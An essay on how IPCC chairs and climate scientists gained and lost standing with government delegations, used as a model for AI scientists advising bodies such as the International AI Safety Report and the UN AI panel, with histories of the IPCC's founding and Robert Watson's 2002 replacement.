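# Climate scientists and IPCC leaders as a model for AI scientists in diplomacy

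## What the IPCC does and what standing means for a scientist in a negotiation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Its members are 195 governments, and scientists write its reports. Since its creation in 1988, its chairs and authors have become familiar figures at the UN climate negotiations, and people designing other scientific bodies, recently including those for artificial intelligence, have repeatedly used it as a model. Since 2023, AI researchers have begun to brief summits, lead international assessments and sit on a UN panel of their own. Whether the climate scientists' experience can guide them depends on what those scientists did in the negotiations and why government delegations listened to them or stopped listening.

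### The treaty and the route from report to negotiator

Countries negotiate on climate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. *Q&A* (Keating, 2026), an explainer for the specialist news site Carbon Brief, describes the treaty's objective as stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The treaty does not specify that level. Its member governments meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and these meetings produced the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

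The IPCC stands outside the treaty. It is four years older and has its own parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. A set of fairly modest procedures ties it to the negotiators. Under Article 21.2 of the convention, according to UNFCCC's *Background* page, the treaty secretariat cooperates with the IPCC so that the panel can respond to the need for objective scientific and technical advice. The COP has told its own science body, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), to seek the IPCC's advice, and SBSTA and the IPCC have a joint working group. When a large report comes out, they hold a special event on it for delegates. UNFCCC's *Cooperation with the IPCC* lists one in 2021 for the report on physical science and two in 2022 for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions.

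In one example, which the IPCC recorded in 2025, its chair made remarks at a UNFCCC event on adaptation, two senior scientists gave a presentation, and its secretary submitted a statement to an opening plenary. Delegates then took up the IPCC's work under several negotiating items, including research and observation. The chair is a guest in the negotiation, while the delegates bargain and decide how much of what they have heard goes into the text.

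The Paris Agreement tightened the link. Every five years, governments now carry out a "global stocktake" of their collective progress, which is meant to inform their next national climate plans. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, point out that IPCC reports had no such formal function before Paris, whereas the stocktake recognises them as the best available science. (AMR is antimicrobial resistance, for which governments are also planning a panel.) Governments therefore now have a reason to fight over when an IPCC report is published.

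### Who does what inside the IPCC

The panel itself is made up of governments. Their delegates meet in a plenary, usually twice a year. According to the IPCC, they decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, the outline of each report and the rules of procedure. They also elect the scientific leadership and approve the finished reports, going through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Roughly 120 governments attend, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that around 40 participate actively, with Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia among the busiest. Because decisions need consensus, delegates have to find some way to accommodate a strong objection from any one government.

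The Bureau sits below the plenary. Governments elect its 34 scientists for one assessment cycle of five to eight years, aiming for regional balance. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) dates the six completed assessments to 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, and the seventh is under way. The Bureau includes the heads of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Two co-chairs lead each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and a host government pays for a small unit to support them.

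Hundreds of volunteer authors write the IPCC's reports. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate them, and the leaders of each working group select them. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the reports. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every substantive comment. A synthesis report then combines the three working group reports. A secretariat of about 15 people in Geneva supports the whole process.

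The panel's rules require its reports to be neutral on policy. IPCC officials usually describe this as "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive". For example, a report may assess how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but it may not recommend adopting one.

### The chair

Five people have held the post since 1988.

| Chair | Years | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert Bolin | 1988–1997 | Sweden | Meteorology |
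| Robert Watson | 1997–2002 | United Kingdom and United States | Atmospheric chemistry |
| Rajendra Pachauri | 2002–2015 | India | Industrial engineering and economics |
| Hoesung Lee | 2015–2023 | South Korea | Energy economics |
| Jim Skea | since 2023 | United Kingdom | Sustainable energy |

The IPCC chair has less power than the title suggests. Under the governing decisions in IPCC (2011), the chair heads the Bureau and a smaller Executive Committee, which handles urgent business between plenaries. If the committee cannot agree on a particularly urgent matter, the chair may make the final decision after considering the weight of opinion in the meeting, and such decisions are reported to the governments. Anyone who speaks for the committee, including the chair, must reflect its views. The chair serves for one assessment cycle, or two if the governments allow it, and receives no pay from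 the IPCC. The British government nominated Skea, and the International Institute for Environment and Development has hosted him, as IIED (2023) announced after the election.

A chair can run meetings, convene people, speak in public and settle small emergencies, but cannot set the budget, choose a report's publication date or approve its summary. Events in late 2026 showed how much lies outside the chair's control. Governments had been arguing since January 2024 over when to publish the three working group reports of the seventh assessment. Some wanted all three published in time for the second global stocktake, which is due to finish at the COP in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later, arguing that developing countries need more time to review and approve them. Skea warned in April 2026 that the 2028 date would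 be feasible only if governments agreed on the schedule before the end of the year.

They met in Addis Ababa in October. Skea set up a contact group, a smaller forum for negotiating a compromise, which produced seven possible timetables and cut them to four, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). Two of these had every working group report out by the autumn of 2028, while the other two let at least one slip into 2029. When no consensus followed, Skea suspended the session, using the one strong procedural tool he had left. He called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the breakdown. When delegates resumed online in December, they agreed a budget for 2027 and put the timetable off until March. Skea spoke of encouraging signals, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, thought the IPCC's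 press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). By the reckoning Skea gave in April, the deferral means the full set of reports will not be ready in time for the stocktake.

### Standing and its two audiences

Delegations in Addis Ababa could ignore Skea's deadline without disputing his knowledge of the subject. The issue was *standing*, which here means the readiness of government delegations to treat a scientist's or a panel's word as a basis for negotiation. Standing differs from fame, scientific reputation and, above all, public trust. It can also be partial, since a delegation can accept a chair's account of the science and still refuse the chair's advice on procedure.

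A scientist may lose standing with governments while keeping it with the public, or the reverse. Watson lost the chair in 2002, after the United States had backed his rival, but kept his scientific reputation. Pachauri stayed in office until 2015, although errors in a report had badly hurt the panel's public reputation in 2010. The two audiences still affect each other, since voters and campaigners press their governments to act on the reports. Hughes and colleagues learned from staff at the IPCC's secretariat that it has come to see the wider public as its target for this reason. But the pressure works slowly and unevenly, and in some countries hardly at all.

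Scientists can also lose standing for reasons unrelated to what they did. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave both the UNFCCC and the IPCC. The IPCC has no exit procedure, so in practice a government leaves when it stops attending, nominating authors and paying. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal notes that the United States had been doing this since 2025. The lost funding matters because the United States had supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. The IPCC has lost its standing with the US government, but 55 authors from American institutions, who joined through other channels, are working on its seventh assessment.

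### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the most widely used explanation of why a delegation accepts one body's word and disregards another's. The paper, a study of how scientific information gets into decisions, names salience, credibility and legitimacy as the three qualities that users look for.

*Credibility* is whether the user thinks the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. The IPCC's founders put most of their effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants. Few delegates can check a climate model themselves, so they judge by proxies such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.

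*Salience* is relevance to the choice a user faces at the time. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because it addressed questions in which the governments of the biodiversity convention had little interest, and those governments largely ignored it.

*Legitimacy* is whether the user regards the process as fair and as having taken different interests into account. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the assessment included too few scientists and perspectives from the third world. Bolin agreed, saying that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. He asked a doubter, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" The IPCC set up a trust fund to pay for travel from poorer countries, but delegates it supports may still have to fly home before the end of a session that runs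 over.

Cash and colleagues hold that information must meet a threshold on all three counts at once, and for several audiences. A report that everyone finds accurate and fair will still fail if it answers the wrong question. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that made the framework widely known, also ties success to raising all three together. This is hard because raising one can lower another. Having officials help frame the questions makes a report more relevant, but it may also make the science look tainted. Keeping officials and scientists apart protects the scientists' credibility but leaves them to guess what officials need.

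The framework's evidence comes from water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, which are very different from a treaty negotiation among nearly 200 states, and the group does not try to say where the thresholds lie. The framework is therefore better at explaining why a body failed than at predicting whether one will. Still, it helps to explain why the two audiences judge the IPCC differently. The public sees mostly the findings and the people who announce them, so its trust depends largely on credibility. Delegations have sat through the plenary and know who wrote what, and for them a complaint about fairness can outweigh even extensive peer review.

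### The two AI bodies

People regularly compare two AI assessments with the IPCC's. Governments commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Independent experts write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel of government nominees, mainly for the governments that attend the follow-up summits. The second comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which the UN General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from over 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the UN, the members elected the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The panel writes a yearly report on AI outside the military field and presents it to the Global Dialogue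 on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the findings. The Dialogue has no power to regulate, and AI has no equivalent of the UNFCCC. Delegations may therefore listen to an AI scientist when they are not yet negotiating a treaty.

### Whether the IPCC has worked

Using the IPCC as a model assumes that it has succeeded, and many people have thought so. Governments set up a similar platform for biodiversity in 2012, and Hughes and colleagues list chemicals, antimicrobial resistance and AI among the fields whose planners have since looked to the IPCC. They judge the IPCC's success by the UNFCCC, though they grant that the panel may not have been the main driver of the treaty. Analysts also credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

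Pearce and Mahony are much less sure in their case study, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: Transferable Model or Cautionary Tale?* They suggest it is fair to ask whether slightly greater certainty about warming in each new report justifies years of unpaid work by thousands of scientists, when global emissions have kept rising since 1988 and some people still publicly doubt that climate change is real. They add that the panel's virtues, such as its search for consensus, have drawbacks. For the 2007 report, some new model results pointed to much faster sea level rise than earlier assessments had, but the report's authors could not agree on results from such a new method and left them out of the headline figures, although a city planning its coastal defences might have preferred to hear about the unlikely bad case.

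Emissions are a weaker test of the IPCC's standing than the quarrel over its timetable, because governments control emissions and the IPCC does not. States would hardly spend six meetings fighting over when reports appear if the reports did not matter to them. But the panel's standing has always varied between countries. Pearce and Mahony cite research that found widespread distrust of the IPCC in India, as a possible vehicle of western diplomatic power, and India was among the countries that wanted the panel out of policy negotiation before 1990. Pearce and Mahony advise anyone planning a similar body to settle early, with many parties involved, how far it should go into questions of value and how openly it should report disagreement among its scientists.

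## How climate scientists and AI researchers reached the negotiating table

Nearly seven years passed between climate scientists' shared warning and a treaty, and governments took over the process from them during that time. Governments first commissioned AI researchers less than eight months after the researchers' best-known open letter, but no treaty negotiation has followed.

### Villach and the Advisory Group

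In the 1980s the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, sponsored a series of invitation-only scientific meetings in Villach, Austria. Experts from 29 countries attended the 1985 meeting. According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), the most discussed finding was that methane and other minor gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide, so changes that scientists had expected in a century might come twice as fast. Bert Bolin, who later chaired the IPCC, wrote the 500-page report. It warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history, and tentatively suggested that governments consider a treaty.

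The participants had come as individuals, which left them free to go this far. It also meant that no government had to respond, and the press ignored them. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who ran UNEP, took up the suggestion. He had just steered governments to the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty on the ozone layer, and wanted to do the same for climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, gives much of the credit for the new urgency to "entrepreneurs" in science and policy like these, though their timing was also lucky, since the ozone talks succeeded and extreme weather struck the United States in the same few years.

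*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) argues that climate science in 1985 was probably at least as strong as ozone science when governments signed the Vienna Convention that year, and much stronger than acid rain science when they signed a treaty on that in 1979. Weak evidence therefore does not explain why a climate treaty did not follow at once. Before the ozone and acid rain talks began, a group of influential governments already wanted a treaty. No such group existed for climate, where any serious response would affect the energy supply of nearly every economy.

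The three sponsors did act on another Villach proposal, setting up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each sponsor nominated two of its six members. Bolin, who was one of them, later told Agrawala that the group had "no money and no muscle". It had no defined list of questions and no duty to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared the members to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations.

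Another member, Gordon Goodman, obtained money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. The Bellagio participants proposed limits per decade of 0.1°C of warming and between 20 and 50 millimetres of sea level rise. Agrawala strongly criticises this proposal, because several members of the Advisory Group had little say in workshops that bore its name, and because scientists have no special qualification to judge what rate of warming is tolerable, which is a question of values. The group's private funding and its links with outspoken environmentalists also made people suspect it of partisanship. In the terms used by Cash and colleagues, the group had credibility but very little legitimacy.

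### Hansen's testimony and the order of events

Popular accounts often start in the summer of 1988. On 23 June, during a drought and heat wave, James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to a US Senate committee. His testimony, printed as Hansen (1988) in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, was more cautious than these accounts suggest. He was 99 percent confident that the warming of the previous 30 years was a real trend and not chance. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was the cause, and said that in his opinion scientists had now detected the effect. He added that its more detailed signs were at best just beginning to emerge, and that nobody could blame a specific drought on it. The Associated Press included the point about the drought in the opening sentence of its story that day, reprinted in *AP Was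 There* (2018).

Hansen was blunter outside the chamber, where he told reporters that lawmakers had to "stop waffling", according to Columbia Magazine twenty years later. Days after his testimony, a conference in Toronto of some 300 people, most of them scientists, called for a 20% cut in emissions by 2005. Within weeks, members of Congress had sponsored bills on carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, had promised to rally other countries.

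Planning for the IPCC began before Hansen's testimony and the Toronto conference. WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change in June 1987, a year before the testimony and some months before Bellagio, and WMO's secretary-general invited governments to join the panel in March 1988. Agrawala concludes that the events of summer 1988 played no part in the decision to create the panel, though they may have increased later interest in it. Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the 1987 workshops, saw more of a connection and traced the panel's origins from Bellagio through Toronto. Hansen helped make climate a subject that politicians had to address, but the form in which governments would take scientific advice was already more or less settled.

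### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

Tolba's letter to Shultz went to a board of American federal agencies, which disagreed widely. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects that rivalry also played a part, because the department was running its own assessment and competing with Villach for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted government experts to work through the disputed science first.

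An intergovernmental assessment gave the Department of Energy the officials it wanted involved, gave the White House time, and gave the two agencies that favoured a treaty a process that would bring other governments closer to one. Having WMO and UNEP run the panel jointly also prevented Tolba, who had annoyed American allies in Latin America during the ozone talks, from running it alone.

The IPCC is an intergovernmental panel, which means its members are states rather than scientists from many countries, as in an international panel. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, describes this choice as new and risky, since no earlier assessment of this size had given policymakers so large a role. Scholars mostly agree that the US government wanted control. De Pryck, who has written a history of the panel, holds that the United States feared the cost of regulation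 and accepted the IPCC on condition that governments ran it. The American Institute of Physics goes further and says the Reagan administration was the panel's main architect. In its account, lobbyists tied to the American fossil fuel industry advised Saudi Arabia and other oil states while delegates worked out the rules, and the consensus requirement was a deliberate "recipe for paralysis".

American pressure only partly explains why other governments went along. Many had more at stake in energy and land use than in ozone, and they wanted to be present for any assessment of those subjects. Poorer countries also had reason to prefer a panel on which they held a seat to an advisory group of six people they had not chosen.

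The paralysis did not come, at least on scientific questions. The American Institute of Physics attributes this to the delegates, most of whom were scientists or came from national weather services. Such delegates expect objections to be backed by reasons, and a delegate who has none will usually give way. This is a persuasive account of disputes over findings, but it explains disputes over procedure much less well. In those, such as the 2026 quarrel in Addis Ababa about the report timetable, a delegation can hold out for years on grounds that no scientist can refute.

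### Bolin and the doubters

According to *The Controlled Panel*, a newsletter history by thegoodclimate, two WMO officials cornered Bolin at the Toronto conference and talked him into taking the chair. From 1968 to 1971 he had chaired the committee behind the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, a joint weather research effort that included both Cold War blocs. He came from neutral Sweden, and colleagues knew him as a good listener. Agrawala suggests that quarrels among the panel's founders also helped. Since none of them could control the panel, all of them could accept an independent scientist, and Bolin's name then attracted other eminent scientists.

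Bolin wanted the doubting countries to take part in the assessment, and the panel both invited them and gave them posts. IPCC (1992) lists A. Al-Gain of Saudi Arabia as vice-chairman and J. A. Adejokun of Nigeria as rapporteur, so two oil exporters held posts alongside the chair. At its first meeting, on 6 February 1989, the Bureau put Al-Gain in charge of a group on how to bring in more developing countries, with members from Brazil, Senegal and Zimbabwe (IPCC, 1989).

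The panel also gave up efficiency to include more participants. WMO had warned in its invitation that the panel should stay small enough to work. At its first plenary, the panel planned a small core membership for each working group, but it soon dropped that plan. In 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 experts from developing countries. The number of governments from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 14 at the first plenary in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

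Bolin insisted that the panel stick to assessment, and he avoided politics. In its tribute to him, WMO credited both for the respect that the panel's reports earned. He even kept the panel from setting priorities for climate research, because he expected its work to become political if its experts could influence funding.

The Times' obituary, *Professor Bert Bolin* (2008), ranks him among the rare "scientific statesmen", though obituaries are usually generous. Dan Reifsnyder, a State Department official who had worked with Bolin for years, is a better witness. In Hevesi (2008), *Bert Bolin, 82, Is Dead; Led U.N. Climate Panel*, Reifsnyder recalls that Bolin "somehow" got people from every country, strongly attached to their own ideas, to produce objective reports that came very close to policy. But Reifsnyder is American, and the oil exporters' conduct suggests that they did not fully trust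 Bolin. They kept pressing for summaries that stressed uncertainty and gases other than carbon dioxide, yet they stayed in the negotiations and endorsed the results. Bolin had won their participation, which may be all a chair can expect in a body that works by consensus.

He also had mixed success with developing countries. Many African governments supported the panel, but Brazil and Mexico distrusted it, and their distrust changed the course of the negotiations.

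### From the first assessment to the treaty

The UN General Assembly's resolution 43/53 of December 1988, which began as a proposal from Malta, asked the IPCC for possible elements of a climate treaty as well as a scientific assessment. The treaty task went to Working Group III, then chaired by a US State Department official. According to research cited in *Origin and Design*, the Americans used the chair to show how well their domestic policies were working and how little urgency there was. The chapter also gives a kinder reading, that confining the political argument to one working group let the scientists in the others get on with their assessment.

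The panel finished its first assessment in August 1990. Its most important finding came from Working Group I, which concluded that if emissions continued unchecked, the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. By most accounts, this finding did much to bring governments into negotiations.

Tolba had hoped to keep the treaty talks small and technical, as he had with ozone. WMO and UNEP had set up a task force of a few officials and experts to prepare them. Brazil and Mexico objected because they saw climate as closely tied to development and had played little part in the IPCC's work so far. They pressed the General Assembly to take charge of the talks, and the United States eventually supported them. In 1990 the Assembly created an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which separated the diplomats' negotiations from the IPCC's scientific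 assessments.

People still moved between the IPCC and the negotiations. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiating committee, had earlier led the IPCC's committee on developing countries, and Bolin spoke at every session of the talks. Governments signed the convention in June 1992, and Ripert later told Agrawala that this would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought that the panel, because it was intergovernmental, had educated many officials who would otherwise have been less willing to negotiate. Ripert had worked inside the panel and was hardly neutral about it, but few people had watched the delegations as closely.

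### Open letters, Bletchley and a report

AI researchers first made their appeal in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

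Bengio also signed the extinction statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and publicly dismissed such fears. Hansen had given senators a probability, a comparison with climate models and several caveats. The extinction statement was too short to include any of these, and it proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

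About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. As with Hansen, the timing does not prove causation. Sunak had his own reason to host a summit, because he wanted Britain to become a centre of AI regulation. Shortly before the summit he proposed a global panel of experts and said the IPCC had inspired the idea. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support a scientific report, which Bengio would chair.

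The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared after six months, in time for a summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, and Britain supplied the secretariat. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN nominated an advisory panel, on which China, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates had members. The panel helped shape the scope and commented on the full draft, but the writers made the final decisions on the content.

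In his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) cites the IPCC as the project's model and notes that the report makes no policy recommendations, as its sponsors had asked. He also calls the IPCC the "International" Panel on Climate Change, a common slip for "Intergovernmental". His own project was international rather than intergovernmental, since governments could nominate and comment but had no vote on the text. Full reports followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and in February 2026, shortly before another in New Delhi.

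The experts of 2024 openly acknowledged that they agreed on little. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Progress over the next two years was closer to what the second group expected. They also disagreed about how likely AI-enabled biological attacks were, and whether society might lose control of AI systems altogether. In the interim report, they attributed much of this disagreement to different expectations about how fast the technology would advance and what society would do to limit the risks. Bengio's writers had to give governments a range of opinions on the dangers that had made the summit urgent, whereas the Villach scientists had presented a common estimate.

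### The proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Several groups had asked for such a body before Bletchley. The fullest plan came in July 2023 from Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The eleven authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sketched four institutions:

- an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks;
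- an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to give poorer societies access to advanced systems;
- an AI Safety Project to bring researchers together with the computing power and models that safety research needs.

They expected trouble even with the commission, because there was little research on advanced AI and governments would try to politicise the work. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a narrower request in the *Financial Times* for an independent, expert-led body that would tell governments what AI systems could do and how they were likely to develop.

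Governments have set up little besides the assessment. National AI safety institutes have formed a network that does a small part of the work proposed for the AI Safety Project, but no international body monitors compliance with safety standards. Ho and colleagues had proposed an intergovernmental commission, but the assessment that came out of Bletchley was closer to Suleyman and Schmidt's panel of experts.

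By 2024 the limits of the Bletchley arrangement were clear. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credit the report with accomplishing a great deal quickly, but point to its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short mandate, which was about to expire. They add that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategic interests. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had recommended a scientific panel open to the whole world, and in September 2024 member states promised one in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

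The General Assembly kept the promise in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which created the UN AI panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegates adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointment of the panel's members six months later went to a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the delegates' speeches, which show what each side thought it had obtained.

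Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and called their full inclusion "key". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations summary.

Much as in 1990, a small group of governments and experts had begun the work, countries with little part in it wanted a forum where they all had seats, and the General Assembly provided one. The Assembly had taken over the climate negotiations and left the science with the IPCC, but for AI it set up a second scientific body alongside the first, as well as a forum for discussion.

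### Epistemic communities

The American political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known theory of how experts come to influence agreements between states. He called a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim an *epistemic community*. When governments face a problem they do not understand, they turn to these experts, some of whom take up posts in ministries and international agencies. Officials then begin to see their country's interests differently. Haas developed the idea by studying the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where the governments that had brought marine scientists into their administrations tended to support the effort most strongly.

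The climate scientists of 1985 fit this description well. They agreed on the cause of warming and roughly on its size, and they wanted governments to consider a treaty. One of them, Bolin, moved easily between research and the UN agencies, and their ally Tolba ran one of those agencies. The theory works less well for what came next. The United States responded to the community's influence by designing a panel to limit it, so the experts' success in getting attention reduced their independence somewhat.

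Haas came to regard this as a serious loss. In 2011, he and Casey Stevens argued that the more independent science is from policy, the more influence it can have. *Origin and Design* contrasts this view with the case for the IPCC's design. Ripert believed nearly the opposite, that officials joined the negotiations because their governments belonged to the panel. The two may have been judging different results. Ripert was explaining why so many states signed a convention that contained no binding limits on emissions. A more independent body might have asked for stronger measures, but the Advisory Group had been independent, and governments had bypassed it.

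AI researchers in 2023 met far fewer of Haas's conditions. Many shared a worry, but they disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were and whether experiments with existing systems could settle the matter. They also had no common policy. The March letter called for a pause, the May statement proposed no specific policy, and other researchers wanted governments to focus on harms AI was already causing. Within months, heads of government were nevertheless meeting to discuss the group's concerns, even though a group this divided should have had little influence according to Haas's theory.

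Haas's theory still holds if we distinguish access from influence. Haas wanted to explain why states change their policies, and at Bletchley states agreed to very little beyond further meetings and a report. A divided profession can put a subject on the agenda, but it has much more difficulty telling delegations what to agree to.

### What opened the door

| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' warning | Villach, 1985 | Open letters, March and May 2023 |
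| Governments ask for an assessment | WMO council, June 1987 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
| First assessment | August 1990 | Interim report, May 2024; full report, January 2025 |
| General Assembly acts | Endorses the IPCC, December 1988 | Creates the UN AI panel, August 2025 |
| Treaty | 1992 | None |

Climate scientists had spent decades before Villach building shared measurements and research programmes, much of it through WMO, to which national weather services belonged. They could seek a hearing through agencies that governments already funded and staffed. AI researchers had no comparable institutions, but they had a few eminent figures, company heads who signed the same warning as researchers, a public newly aware of chatbots, and one government that wanted to host.

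This second route is quicker, but it leaves the scientists dependent on whoever invited them. Britain could commission a report in days and provide its staff, but it could not give Bengio's writers the claim on other governments that the IPCC had through their membership. Bengio and Hinton's eminence was also a weaker credential than it looked, because a delegation that disliked their views could find a third winner of the same prize who disagreed with them.

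## How chairs are chosen and removed

A government that dislikes the chair of the IPCC can nominate somebody else and ask other governments for their votes. Nobody had contested the post before April 2002, when 76 governments voted to replace Robert Watson with Rajendra Pachauri. Governments don't vote on who leads the two AI assessments. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead one, and the members of the other chose Bengio and Maria Ressa from among themselves to lead it.

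### How governments elect the chair

Only governments may nominate candidates. Under the election rules in IPCC (2022), they should submit each nominee's curriculum vitae and disclosure of interests form at least a month before the vote, but they may also nominate someone from the floor at the meeting. A committee with two members from each of six world regions then draws up the list of nominees.

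Every delegation has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Delegates vote in secret, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. If nobody gets that many, the two leading candidates go to a second ballot.

Each government has one vote in the election of a chair, so it needs to persuade a majority to get its way. Most of the plenary's other decisions need consensus, which lets one determined government hold up a budget or a timetable. Majority voting favours regions with many members, especially Africa, which has 54.

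The election rules contain no procedure for dismissing a chair. If a chair resigns or cannot continue, the Bureau agrees on a vice-chair to act as chair until governments elect a successor at the next session. Governments that want to remove a chair who won't step down can press for a resignation or wait for the next election. They could also agree to change the rules, which only the panel can amend.

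### The campaign against Watson

Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist, was chief scientist of the World Bank and had been an environmental adviser to President Clinton. As chair of the IPCC, he had overseen its third assessment, published in 2001, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. That year Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

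On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after Bush took office, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. According to the Climate Files archive entry *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, the memo complained of "Clinton/Gore carry-overs with aggressive agendas" in the American IPCC team and recommended posts for Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two scientists who doubted the case for alarm. It also argued for delaying the panel's proceedings and included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

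The memo stayed private for more than a year. Meanwhile, in September 2001, India nominated Pachauri, an engineer and economist who ran the Tata Energy Research Institute in New Delhi and was already a vice-chair of the panel. His was the only nomination received by the deadline of 15 March 2002, according to Giles (2002) in *Nature*. The panel's deputy secretary, Renate Christ, told Giles that there was no clear procedure and that late nominations might still count.

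At the start of April, *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (Revkin, 2002) reported in the New York Times that the State Department had decided not to renominate Watson, after a year of urging from energy industry lobbyists. Ralph Cicerone, who had led a review of the IPCC's findings at the White House's request, had written to the department in Watson's defence, warning that a chair from outside atmospheric science would weaken the panel's emphasis on science. Later that day the department announced its support for Pachauri, stressing that he would be the first chair from a developing country. The announcement, *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (U.S. Department of State, 2002), also nominated the American atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon as a co-chair of Working Group I, so the United States was still seeking a place in the panel's leadership.

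The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and published the text on 3 April. NRDC also reported in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) that lobbyists for coal companies, electric utilities and carmakers had joined ExxonMobil's call for a new chair in meetings at the State Department that week.

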